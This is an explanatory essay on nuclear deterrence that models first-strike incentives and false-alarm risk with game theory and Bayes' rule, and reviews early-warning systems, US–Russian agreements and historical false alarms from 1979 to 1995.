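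All-out nuclear war would destroy many times the value of any territory. If the losses were 100 times the territory's value, B would hand over all of it rather than fight, whatever it knew about A. A would do the same if B were making the demands. The model then gives everything to whichever side makes the demand, which is the old problem of how anyone can believe a threat of mutual ruin. The model does not describe a deliberate first strike, and it includes no advantage to striking first.

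The obvious exception would be a country that had secretly learned to track its rival's submarines, since it could expect to win a nuclear war with little damage to itself. The rival would still face ruin if its bluff failed. If war meant a loss of 100 for the rival alone, and the example's other numbers stayed the same, a weak rival would bluff only if it put the chance that its opponent knew it was weak below about 0.3 per cent.

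A limited conflict between nuclear powers can satisfy the condition, but only if both think it very unlikely to escalate. Suppose each side again loses 0.1 from the fighting, but also faces a small chance of a nuclear exchange in which it would lose 100 times the value of the prize. A 0.15 per cent chance adds 0.15 to each side's expected loss, bringing it to the limit of 0.25. A higher chance makes a peaceful settlement possible again, for much the same reason that Schelling's shared risk can deter.

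The model fits best when the dispute is small and the weakness is secret. A government whose new missile has failed its tests might keep bargaining as if the missile worked, because it does not know whether its rival has read the test reports. A rival that has stolen the reports can't easily say so.

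## How does the ability to detect a launch steady each side's expectations?

A government that can detect missile launches would rather its rival knew, because a rival that expects its launch to be detected has less to gain from a surprise attack. The government would also struggle to hide its warning satellites, since other countries can track their orbits. By contrast, a government that has stolen its rival's test reports has to keep the theft secret.

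### Flame and radar

A warning satellite has to detect a missile in the first few minutes of flight, while its engines are still burning and giving off an infrared glow. According to Shephard Media's *Russia revives early warning satellite system with enhanced capabilities*, these satellites fly either in geosynchronous orbits, which keep pace with the Earth's rotation, or in elongated orbits that take them 40,000 to 50,000 kilometres out.

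Once a missile's engines stop, satellites have little heat left to detect, and the next evidence comes from ground radars when the missile rises above their horizon. Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian major general, writes in *Stabilizing Decisions* that Russia needs both because its older satellites could show where missiles came from and roughly how many there were, but not where they were going. Radars along the border calculate the destinations, and Russian leaders would decide whether to launch only after receiving the radar data.

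Planners call this double check *dual phenomenology* because the two sensors rely on different physical effects. A fault that causes a false alarm in an infrared telescope is unlikely to produce a matching radar track minutes later. The Soviet Union could never fully rely on the check, as Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2015) explains. Satellites would have added little warning time if the missiles came from submarines, and Soviet satellites of that generation could not detect submarine launches. The second confirmation therefore had to come from instruments that registered nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

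The Carnegie Endowment (2015), a think tank, puts the flight time of strategic missiles at 15 to 30 minutes. If it takes ten minutes to confirm a warning by radar, and five to send an order and get missiles out of their silos, a 30-minute flight leaves 15 minutes for the decision and a 15-minute flight leaves none.

### Four steps to calm

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model has no satellites or radar, but it is easy to add them to the payoff table. Let $r$ be the probability that a side detects an incoming attack and fires back before the missiles land. The result is then the same as if both sides had struck at once. If both sides' sensors are equally good, the payoffs from striking first and from being struck first become

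$$F'=(1-r)F+rW, \qquad S'=(1-r)S+rW,$$

and the first-strike advantage shrinks in proportion:

$$F'-S'=(1-r)(F-S).$$

In the earlier case of vulnerable forces, with $V=0$, $F=-10$, $W=-50$ and $S=-100$, setting $r$ to 90 per cent lowers the value of striking first from −10 to −46 and raises the value of being struck first from −100 to −55. The first-strike advantage falls from 90 points to 9. The next table shows how each side's break-even belief changes, including when only one side has sensors.

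| Who can detect an attack? | American break-even belief | Russian break-even belief |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 17% | 17% |
| The United States, secretly | 67% | 17% |
| The United States, and Russia knows it | 67% | 48% |
| Both sides, and both know it | 90% | 90% |

The United States becomes calmer in four steps, and Russia with it:

1. The United States can detect a Russian launch. This step depends only on equipment. American leaders have less to lose by waiting, so they would need to be 67 per cent sure of an attack before striking first, even if nobody in Moscow had heard of the sensors.
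2. Russian leaders know about the sensors, so they expect a surprise attack to meet a reply already in the air. This step depends on evidence that Moscow can see. The equipment is the same in the second and third rows of the table, and the rise from 17 to 48 per cent comes entirely from what Russia has learned.
3. American leaders know that Russian leaders know. They need not worry that Moscow is tempted by a surprise attack that would in fact fail. For this, Washington needs evidence that Moscow has seen the evidence.
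4. Russian leaders know that as well, so they have less reason to fear an American attack launched out of fear of them.

The later steps in this chain of knowledge matter less if the earlier ones are secure. American leaders with good sensors would attack only if they thought a Russian attack was at least 67 per cent likely, so they could badly misjudge Moscow's beliefs without reaching that threshold. But sensors that Russia didn't know about could not steady its expectations, just as a secret Doomsday Machine could not deter anyone. Russia's threshold would still be 17 per cent, and Washington would have good reason to worry about that.

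Detection can also restore peace in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, where slightly different readings cause it to break down. Their condition for peace, $V-F>W-S$, fails for vulnerable forces without sensors, but holds if both sides have sensors that lead to a timely reply more than 44 per cent of the time. In their version for unequal sides, American sensors alone would be enough if they worked more than 83 per cent of the time and Russia knew it.

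If forces are secure, sensors of the same quality raise the break-even belief only from 99 to 99.9 per cent. These figures also leave out false alarms, which can undo much of the benefit.

### Would anyone fire on a warning?

The figures assume that leaders would fire when warned. If both sides detected nine attacks in ten but fired in time after only a third of those warnings, the break-even belief with vulnerable forces would drop from 90 to 39 per cent.

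American policy is to keep the option of launching during an attack without depending on it. In the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration said that the United States could launch during an attack, but that its forces were "postured to withstand an initial attack". The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) keeps this position and adds that the president has directed the military to continue reducing any pressure to launch while under attack. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy think tank, notes that a president does not have to launch when a warning comes in.

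In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) explain why the option to launch land-based missiles within minutes is worth keeping even if nobody expects to use it. Submarines at sea are hard to find and bombers can take off, but land-based missiles can leave their silos only by being fired. If Russia knows that a president might launch them within minutes, it cannot count on destroying them on the ground, or on the president pausing long enough to be talked into backing down. They still consider such a launch a remote possibility. A president would feel real pressure only during a massive attack that looked likely to succeed, and would then have "a limited number of minutes" to decide.

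This policy may change. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is conducting a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a formal posture review. Later the same month, the Arms Control Association (2026) reported plans to revise the employment guidance to put more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes.

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) allows a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch. Its stated aim is to make a potential adversary realise that retaliation is inevitable, but it also lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use as a principle. Moscow therefore wants Washington to be sure that Russia would retaliate, but unsure when, where and on what scale.

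The vocabulary adds some uncertainty that nobody intended. Gennady Khromov, who worked for decades with the Soviet commission in charge of the arms industry, left handwritten notes on the Soviet terms. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) published them, and they separate three kinds of reply:

| Soviet term | When the order to fire is given | Nearest English term |
|---|---|---|
| *Vstrechnyy udar* | Before any warhead has landed | Launch on warning |
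| *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* | After the first warheads land, with others still on the way | Launch from under attack |
| *Otvetnyy udar* | After the attack | Retaliation after riding out the attack |

Writers often translate the middle term as "launch on warning", which Podvig thinks is wrong. Khromov says the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning and did not work seriously on the middle option until the early 1980s. Engineers hardened the R-36M2 missile, including its electronics, to fly through the cloud of a nuclear explosion. Khromov says this cost as much as building hardened silos had a decade earlier. Chambers and colleagues found American usage of "launch under attack" and "launch on warning" so muddled that they coined their own term, "employ before destruction".

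The Soviet Union still used early warning to give leaders time to send the preliminary command described earlier, without which a launch was physically impossible. Podvig says the system sorted alarms into levels such as "a single target" or "a massive launch". The duty officer at the General Staff then set up a conference call, which probably had to include the head of the country, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. It is unknown whether Russia still works this way. Vladimir Putin has described a scenario that sounds like launch on warning, but Podvig sees no reason why the basic procedure would have changed, since Russia's geography still leaves too little time to launch on warning.

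Dvorkin proposed that both presidents give up launch on warning, arguing that this would not weaken deterrence because each side has forces that would survive an attack. If that is true, the payoff table supports him, because the break-even belief would fall only from 99.9 to 99 per cent. With vulnerable forces it would fall to 17 per cent. Dvorkin admitted that neither side could yet verify such a promise, and compared it to their equally unverifiable pledges not to aim missiles at each other. But a government that gives up launch on warning protects itself from its own mistakes, whether or not the other side believes its promise.

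### Seeing that the other side can see

The American system has a geographic advantage. Chambers and colleagues list radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, two generations of infrared satellites, and sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The United States launched the last satellite of the newer generation, the Space Based Infrared System, in 2022. In the 2022 review, the Department of Defense described its sensors as "survivable and redundant" and said they would give the president time to deliberate in the most plausible crises. Russia can check some of this because the radars are enormous buildings and the satellites are in known orbits.

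Russia's satellites are much harder to judge, and outside observers have recently disagreed about them. Russia launched six new Tundra satellites between 2015 and 2022. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2025) counted three working satellites in March 2025 and considered their coverage not very reliable. In December it lowered the count to perhaps one, because the others had stopped making their usual orbit corrections (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2025).

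Podvig partly retracted this within weeks. The previous generation of satellites spotted missiles against the darkness of space, so they had to keep closely to their orbits, and one that drifted had usually failed. Tundra satellites can apparently look straight down at the Earth, which leaves them more room to drift. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell noticed that the high points of four satellites' orbits had barely moved over the Earth's surface. Scott Tilley, who tracks satellites by their radio signals, found that all four were transmitting normally and had begun shifting west at about the same time, as if by plan. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2026) called these arguments fairly convincing, though Podvig still doubted that the satellites were healthy.

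The United States government presumably knows more about Russia's early-warning satellites than outside observers do, but an expert who has followed the system for decades could not tell whether one satellite was working or four. American leaders need this kind of evidence to judge whether Russia could detect a launch. If they wrongly thought Russia had lost its satellites, they would overestimate what a surprise attack could achieve. Russian leaders who suspected this would become more nervous, even if every satellite were working.

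According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Early warning*, four working satellites could watch all the likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably need the full ten that Russia planned. The same page lists eleven radar sites as operational, including one in Belarus. But according to an August update (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2026), it is not known whether the radars at Armavir in southern Russia are working again after Ukrainian drones damaged them in May 2024.

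Russia has gone without early-warning satellites before, from the autumn of 2014, when its last two old ones failed, until it launched the first Tundra in November 2015. Podvig called this "a loss, but not a dramatic one", since Russian procedures did not depend on satellites. Russia still had its radars, submarines and mobile missiles. The year passed quietly, which suggests that satellites matter less when forces are secure, though it was only one year and included no major nuclear crisis.

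### Telling each other

Neither side can tell from a satellite's orbit what the other's operators are thinking when something odd appears on their screens. Washington and Moscow have several agreements that help with this, all made before the current tension.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline, a direct written link between their capitals, in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A denial sent over it is hard to trust because a leader who planned an attack would also deny it, which is the problem Baliga and Sjöström described. Messages are more useful when the other side can check them. For example, if one side reports that a missile has gone off by accident and will land in the sea off Canada, the other can confirm this by radar within minutes. Under a 1971 agreement, each government must also tell the other at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects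 or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war.

The 1988 agreement on launch notification requires each country to give at least 24 hours' notice before firing a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice includes the planned date, the launch area and the place where the warheads should land. For a submarine launch, the notice need only name a quarter of an ocean or a particular sea, so it does not reveal the submarine's position. The agreement keeps a test from looking like an attack. It also lets both sides watch the same event at a time they both know, so each can check its sensors and assume that the other is doing the same.

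New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, let each side check forces that had not been fired. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year, required regular exchanges of data, and banned interference with the satellites and other remote sensors used to check compliance. In the 2022 review, the Department of Defense said it kept only one warhead on each land-based missile to reduce an adversary's incentive to strike first. An attacker would have to use at least one warhead to destroy one. But the department also said it could put more warheads on some of these missiles. Russian inspectors used to be able to count the warheads on a missile they had chosen, so Moscow didn't have to rely on the department's statements.

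Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, while promising to keep to the numerical limits, and the United States then withheld its data and notifications. The treaty allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021, so it ended in February 2026. Washington's 2024 commitment to observe the limits applied only while the treaty lasted. Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for one more year if the United States did too, but without inspections each side would learn very little from the other's promise.

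In June 2000 Putin and President Bill Clinton signed an agreement to open a joint warning centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would share data on missile launches from their warning systems. A smaller version had already worked over the New Year of 2000, when Russian officers sat with Americans at an air force base in Colorado in case the "millennium bug" in computer clocks produced a false warning. The Moscow centre never opened, after disputes that included who would pay taxes and who would be liable for accidents. It would have come closer than any other arrangement to Aumann's public event, because officers from both sides would have seen the same data and seen each other looking at it.

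| Arrangement | What each side could learn from it | Position after February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | The other side's explanation of an event | Separate agreement with no end date |
| Agreement on accidents, 1971 | That the other side's warning system has detected something strange | Separate agreement with no end date |
| Launch notification, 1988 | When and where a test will happen | Separate agreement with no end date; Russia said in 2023 that it would go on observing it |
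| New START inspections and data | How many warheads and launchers the other side has | Ended |
| New START ban on interfering with satellites | That its view of the other side's forces would continue | Ended |
| Joint warning centre, 2000 | What the other side's sensors show | Never opened |

The evidence that has lapsed was mostly about forces, and the evidence that remains is about launches. Losing the ban on interference could affect both. Stein (2026) reports in *Taking LEO Off the Board* that Russia sees destroying American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war.

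### Paying for the other side's padlock

Schelling's example of a distrustful partner who buys a padlock for a colleague who can't afford one suggests that a government should sometimes pay to improve its enemy's warning system. Suppose the United States has good sensors and Russia has none, as in the third row of the earlier table. Giving Russia equally good sensors would raise its break-even belief from 48 to 90 per cent, because Russian leaders would no longer have to fear a surprise attack. The United States would lose its chance to surprise Russia, but that chance was worth −10, less than peace, so American leaders who prefer peace would give up little.

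In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) suggested that the two countries swap land so that each could build observation posts on the other's soil, because the Earth's curvature limits the range of radar. He argued that this kind of cooperation does not need trust, and might even be easier if both sides openly admitted that they did not trust each other. Ancient rulers who hated each other drank from the same glass and deliberately exchanged spies so that each could get authentic information.

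In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard took the point about spies further, suggesting that a country might do better to give foreign spies immunity than to prosecute them. A government that is not preparing an attack can say so, but its enemy need not believe it. A spy who has looked for preparations and found none may be the only witness the enemy will trust. But the spy is convincing mainly because the host has not arranged what he sees, and if the host protects him, his employers may wonder whether it has arranged that too.

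Helping an adversary detect launches also conflicts with a long-standing aim of American planning. The 2024 guidance requires forces that can reduce an adversary's ability to use its nuclear weapons, which works best while the adversary's missiles are still on the ground. A government that wants that option in a desperate crisis has a reason not to improve the adversary's warning system. Elbridge Colby, who leads the Pentagon's current review, has said he wants to put less emphasis on this aim, according to the Arms Control Association.

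Schelling warned that an arrangement like this can go out of date quickly. A satellite that seems a harmless source of warning one year may help a surprise attacker find targets the next. Szilard's spies have the same drawback, since a spy who can report that nobody is preparing the missiles for launch can also report where they are.

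## What happens when a warning may be false?

The break-even beliefs in the previous section are based on the assumption that warning systems may miss an attack but never give a false alarm. Real systems make both mistakes. How seriously leaders should take a warning depends on how often the system is wrong and how likely an attack seemed before the warning.

Suppose a system catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one period out of every 1,000. If $q_0$ is the chance of attack before the warning, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance afterwards:

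$$q=\frac{0.99\,q_0}{0.99\,q_0+0.001\,(1-q_0)}.$$

In calm times $q_0$, the probability of an attack in a given period before any warning, might be 1 in 10,000. A million such periods would contain about 100 attacks, of which the system would catch 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that a warning was real would therefore be about 9 per cent. If a crisis raised $q_0$ to 1 in 100, a million periods would contain about 9,900 warnings of real attacks and 990 false alarms, and the chance that a warning was real would be about 91 per cent.

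In the earlier example of vulnerable forces, a side whose opponent can also detect launches breaks even between firing and waiting when the probability of a real attack is 48 per cent. It should wait after the warning in a calm period and fire after the one in a crisis. A side with secure forces breaks even at 99 per cent, so it should wait after both warnings.

### Fear in the starting estimate

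Each side's estimate of $q_0$ depends partly on how frightened it thinks the other side is. American leaders might see only 1 chance in 10,000 that Russia would attack without a warning of its own. But suppose they know that Russian leaders put the chance of an American attack at 1 in 100 and have vulnerable forces. Russia would then fire on any warning, including a false one. If its warning system is as good as the American one, false warnings add 1 chance in 1,000, and $q_0$ rises to 11 in 10,000. An American warning now means a 52 per cent chance of attack, so American leaders with vulnerable forces would fire too.

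This partly justifies Moscow's fear. Even if the Russians had started calm, knowing that the Americans would fire on a false alarm would raise their own $q_0$ to 11 in 10,000, and they would fire on a warning too. Two vulnerable powers can settle into either of two patterns with the same equipment and the same intentions. If each expects the other to sit out a false alarm, a warning has a 9 per cent chance of being real and neither fires. If each expects the other to fire, that chance rises to 52 per cent and both fire. The second pattern can't arise between powers with secure forces, because they would need to be 99 per cent sure before firing.

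A second warning system helps most when it gives no warning. The last column of the table applies to a second system that is as good as the first and whose errors are unrelated to the first system's errors.

| Chance of attack before the warning | After one system reports an attack | If the second system then reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 11 in 10,000 | 52% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 9% |

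### Choosing how often to be wrong

In his chapter on surprise attack, Schelling let each side choose its own error rate. A warning system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. Spending more on the system can reduce both errors. But with a given system, officers who demand less evidence before responding will respond to more real attacks and also attack by mistake more often.

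Let $R$ be the system's reliability, the chance that it identifies an attack in time, and $B$ the chance that a false alarm makes its owner attack. A more reliable setting brings more false alarms, so $B=f(R)$, where $f$ rises with $R$. If $A$ is the basic risk from Schelling's earlier game, the chance that a side attacks through madness or accident, then its total chance of attacking is

$$P=A+B-AB.$$

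The payoffs are those of the earlier game, in which peace is worth 1 and a successful surprise $h$. But an attack now achieves surprise only if the other side's system misses it, so attacking a side that holds its fire is worth $(1-R_2)h$. Side 1 does best with the setting at which

$$f'(R_1)=\frac{P_2h(1-B_1)}{(1-P_2)\,[1-h(1-R_2)]-P_2h(1-R_1)}.$$

The left-hand side is the extra risk of a mistaken attack that comes with a little more reliability. The right-hand side is the extra risk worth accepting, which grows with $P_2$, the chance that the other side attacks. If $h$ is 0.5, both systems are 90 per cent reliable and false alarms are rare, a side facing a 20 per cent chance of attack should accept about 0.13 percentage points more false-alarm risk for each extra percentage point of reliability. At a 40 per cent chance, it should accept 0.36.

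When one side makes its warning system more sensitive, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake. The other side then makes its own system more sensitive, which gives the first a reason to go further. This is the multiplier that Schelling had failed to find in the simpler game. Depending on the numbers, the adjustments may die out or grow. But a more sensitive opponent is also more likely to detect a mistaken attack and retaliate, which gives each side a reason to make its own system less sensitive.

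A made-up case in which each side has only two settings shows why both lose. Here $h$ is 0.5 and the basic risk is 20 per cent on each side. The cautious setting detects 50 per cent of attacks and carries a 2 per cent risk of a mistaken attack, while the sensitive setting detects 90 per cent and carries a 7 per cent risk. The table shows what this side gets.

| | Other side cautious | Other side sensitive |
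|---|---|---|
| This side cautious | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| This side sensitive | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Each side does better with the sensitive setting, whatever the other side does. Both therefore choose it and get 0.55, when they would have got 0.61 if both had shown restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling found that the outcome is the same whether each side watches the other's settings and adjusts, or knows only what equipment the other has and must guess its settings.

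Having no warning systems would be better still, at 0.64. When the two sides are identical, each is as likely to win by surprise as to lose by it, so these chances cancel and leave $(1-P)^2$, the probability that neither side attacks. False alarms can only reduce that probability. If one side has a much lower basic risk than the other, it may prefer that both keep some warning.

The result reverses when forces are so vulnerable that a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace. If $h$ is 1.5 and there are no warning systems, both sides attack at once and get 0. With the cautious setting, attacking a side that holds its fire is worth only 0.75, so both hold their fire and get 0.61 as before. They have to accept some false alarms because the warning systems keep the peace.

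### Bargaining over a decision rule

An agreement to be less jumpy is hard to enforce. Each side can see the other's radars, but $R$ and $B$ also depend on how long an officer will wait to be sure and what risks he will take in an emergency. A breach would be discovered only once it had caused a war, too late to enforce the agreement. Schelling thought the complete absence of a warning system might be visible enough to verify, but sides with vulnerable forces can't give up their warning systems.

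Schelling suggested that governments bargain instead over what they can see, and his advice about paying for the other side's padlock applies here. Some improvements in warning equipment could make both sides less safe, though, by leading them to choose settings with more false alarms. A third nuclear power also makes restraint less attractive, because each side needs warning against it too. Schelling compared this situation to two armed watchmen in a dark building, each looking out for burglars, who would still do well to agree to be a little slower to shoot.

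The other remedy is to depend less on warning. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) wrote, "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." Bombers kept in the air might have more accidents than bombers on the ground, but they can survive a surprise attack, which gives both sides time to check an ambiguous warning. In the warning-system model, secure forces mean a smaller $h$. When $h$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the false-alarm risk worth accepting for one point of reliability falls from 0.13 points to about 0.01.

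Allies who shared a deterrent would face the same trade-off when voting on whether to retaliate. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) imagines four states that jointly own one, though no such alliance exists today. In the most favourable case, each member has an 85 per cent chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 5 per cent chance after a false alarm.

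| Votes needed | Chance of retaliating after a real attack | Chance of retaliating by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 0.05% |
| 4 | 52.2% | 0.0006% |

Aambø prefers a threshold of two votes. Averaged over thirteen cases, many with less reliable members, it gives a 92 per cent chance of justified retaliation and a 12 per cent chance of mistaken retaliation. But the method ranks rules by subtracting the second figure from the first, so it treats mistaken retaliation as no worse than a failure to retaliate, which is hard to accept for nuclear weapons. Requiring three votes in the favourable case would still deter any attacker who valued its gain at no more than eight times its loss from retaliation.

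The calculation also assumes that members make errors independently, which Aambø admits is unlikely. Allies who rely on the same satellites could all receive the same false warning.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 a single mistake reached several command posts at once. A test scenario simulating a Soviet missile attack got into the live displays of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and NORAD's system passed it on automatically. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, described what followed in a secret memorandum to President Carter, which is part of Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's screens showed an attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars detected nothing either.

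Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed the discrepancy within a minute because they also received data directly from the sensors. Brown reported that they had identified the alarm as false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way.

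Accounts differ on how far the alert went. The Arms Control Association states that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), a confidential briefing for NATO allies, gives the same account. Brown had reason to be reassuring, but misleading the president about this would have been a considerable risk. Ten fighters took off, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) from the National Security Archive, an institute that publishes declassified documents. The plane from which a president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

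The best-known story about these alarms concerns Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. According to Robert Gates, later defence secretary, Brzezinski got a call at 3 a.m. reporting that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back and was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call reported that the other warning systems showed nothing. Gates placed this in November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980, when an alarm did begin early in the morning.

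*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee, traces the June alarm. At 2.26 a.m. SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and more 18 seconds later. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's crews ran to their bombers and started the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and after a while the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles too.

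A faulty 46-cent chip was replacing zeros with twos in the messages that NORAD sent to the other posts. NORAD could not see the error because it had no display of what it was transmitting. Within minutes all the command posts had concluded the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and displays at different posts showed different attacks.

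The Pentagon's duty officer called a formal conference to end the incident, so that everyone would know there was no threat. In Aumann's terms, this was a public event. But the procedure for such a conference also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare to fly, and the plane took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the same thing happened again. SAC crews started their engines once more, but according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the staff contained this alarm without another conference at that level.

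Two less dramatic alarms came closer to the problem in the table, because a sensor had detected something real. On 3 October 1979 a West Coast radar reported with "high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar was tracking an old rocket body falling out of orbit. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, was on the line and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". He writes in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to call in Brzezinski and Brown. The officer held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing.

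In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands during training. The projected landing area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, a conference to assess the threat ended after five minutes, when officers had worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

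### What Moscow knew

The Soviet leadership seems to have learned of the November alarm from the newspapers. The two countries had signed a secret protocol on urgent nuclear messages in 1976, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). But the message that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter four days after the alarm mentions only "reports". In the message, which Secretary of State Vance (1979) passed on, Brezhnev wrote that such errors must be excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent". The Archive could not establish whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the American aircraft taking off.

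Washington doubted that the worry was sincere. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom called the message "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" against NATO's plan to put new nuclear missiles in Europe. The official reply described it as "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, an adviser on Soviet policy, disagreed in a State Department (1979) memorandum, asking whether Americans would not be concerned by news of a similar Soviet alarm. A worried government and one seeking a propaganda victory would have written much the same letter, so the letter alone could not show which kind had sent it. This is again the problem with talk that Baliga and Sjöström describe.

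In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw an American alert on their own warning systems might set off a chain reaction. An unnamed official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." If both sides had gone on alert, they would then have had to stand down. Schelling had warned in 1960 that whichever side relaxed first might leave itself vulnerable, and suggested working out a joint timetable in advance.

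### Five missiles in 1983

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a much worse time. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Soviet intelligence had been watching for preparations for a nuclear strike since 1981. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike under cover of that autumn's NATO exercises.

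Shortly after midnight, a new satellite system reported the launch of an American land-based missile, and then of four more. The duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to report to his superiors before any missile could have risen above the radars' horizon. He told them it was a malfunction, because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and he did not trust the new system. Some minutes later the radars still showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably caused the false alarm.

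Petrov later said that he had been no more than about 50 per cent sure. But his reasoning about the number five was sound. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, then seeing five cuts the odds of attack a hundredfold, as much as if a second system had detected nothing. In the crisis case, the probability of attack falls from 91 per cent to 9 per cent.

Petrov had no power to launch anything, and Soviet procedures favoured waiting. A report of a real attack would still have frightened leaders who already half expected one. Washington had no reason to suspect anything had happened, and the story became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

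### A rocket from Norway in 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. It looked on Russian radar like a missile fired from a submarine. A nuclear attack would be unlikely to begin with one missile, but Russian planners worried that an attacker might first set off a single high-altitude explosion to blind their radars, so the small number was less reassuring than it had been to Petrov. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

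Within minutes the radar showed that the rocket was heading out to sea, away from Russia. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The 1988 agreement on launch notification did not cover such rockets. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to a decision. Relations with Washington were fairly good, and nothing else suggested an attack.

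### Good checks or good luck?

Brown told Carter that the system had corrected its errors before they could spread dangerously. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people had judged the data correctly. Starting the bombers' engines was only a precaution, and many more steps would have been needed before any bomber could attack.

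The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks officials drew too much comfort from this. If the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious dispute between the two governments, it might have led nervous officers to launch the bombers or worse. Officials also preferred to blame a 46-cent chip rather than the command system's design. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command, worried that safeguards had weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans included an option to launch while under attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that in November 1979 low tension made the officers sceptical from the start.

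The two explanations are compatible. In the table of warnings, a second system that detects no attack cuts the odds of attack by a factor of about a hundred, and the American officers had such a system. It was lucky that an attack had seemed so unlikely beforehand. If forces are vulnerable and the second system detects nothing, a warning would raise leaders' estimate of the chance of attack above 48 per cent only if they had already put it at about 8.5 per cent or more. That is high, but leaders might reach it on the worst day of a crisis. A check that relied on the same faulty data as the warning would give no protection.

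False alarms may also be more common in practice than one in 1,000. Hart and Goldwater counted four alarms in the eighteen months to June 1980 that led to a conference with more senior officers, or about one every 137 days. If the period is a day, an alarm of that kind means a 1.3 per cent chance of attack when $q_0$ is 1 in 10,000, and 58 per cent when it is 1 in 100. A White House memorandum from about 1978, also published by the National Security Archive, lists only seven false alarms since 1960 and records that NORAD's commander had no confidence in any of them. Meanwhile, staff held thousands of lower-level conferences, so the rate depends heavily on which alarms are counted.

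American systems gave false warnings even during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and nobody launched. That supports Brown's view, as does Petrov's decision in 1983. But in 1962 the American forces were far stronger than the Soviet ones, and in 1983 the outcome depended partly on Petrov's distrust of his equipment. Dvorkin thinks a sensible leader would not launch after a report of one or a few missiles, but he would not count on leaders to decide sensibly within minutes in a crisis.

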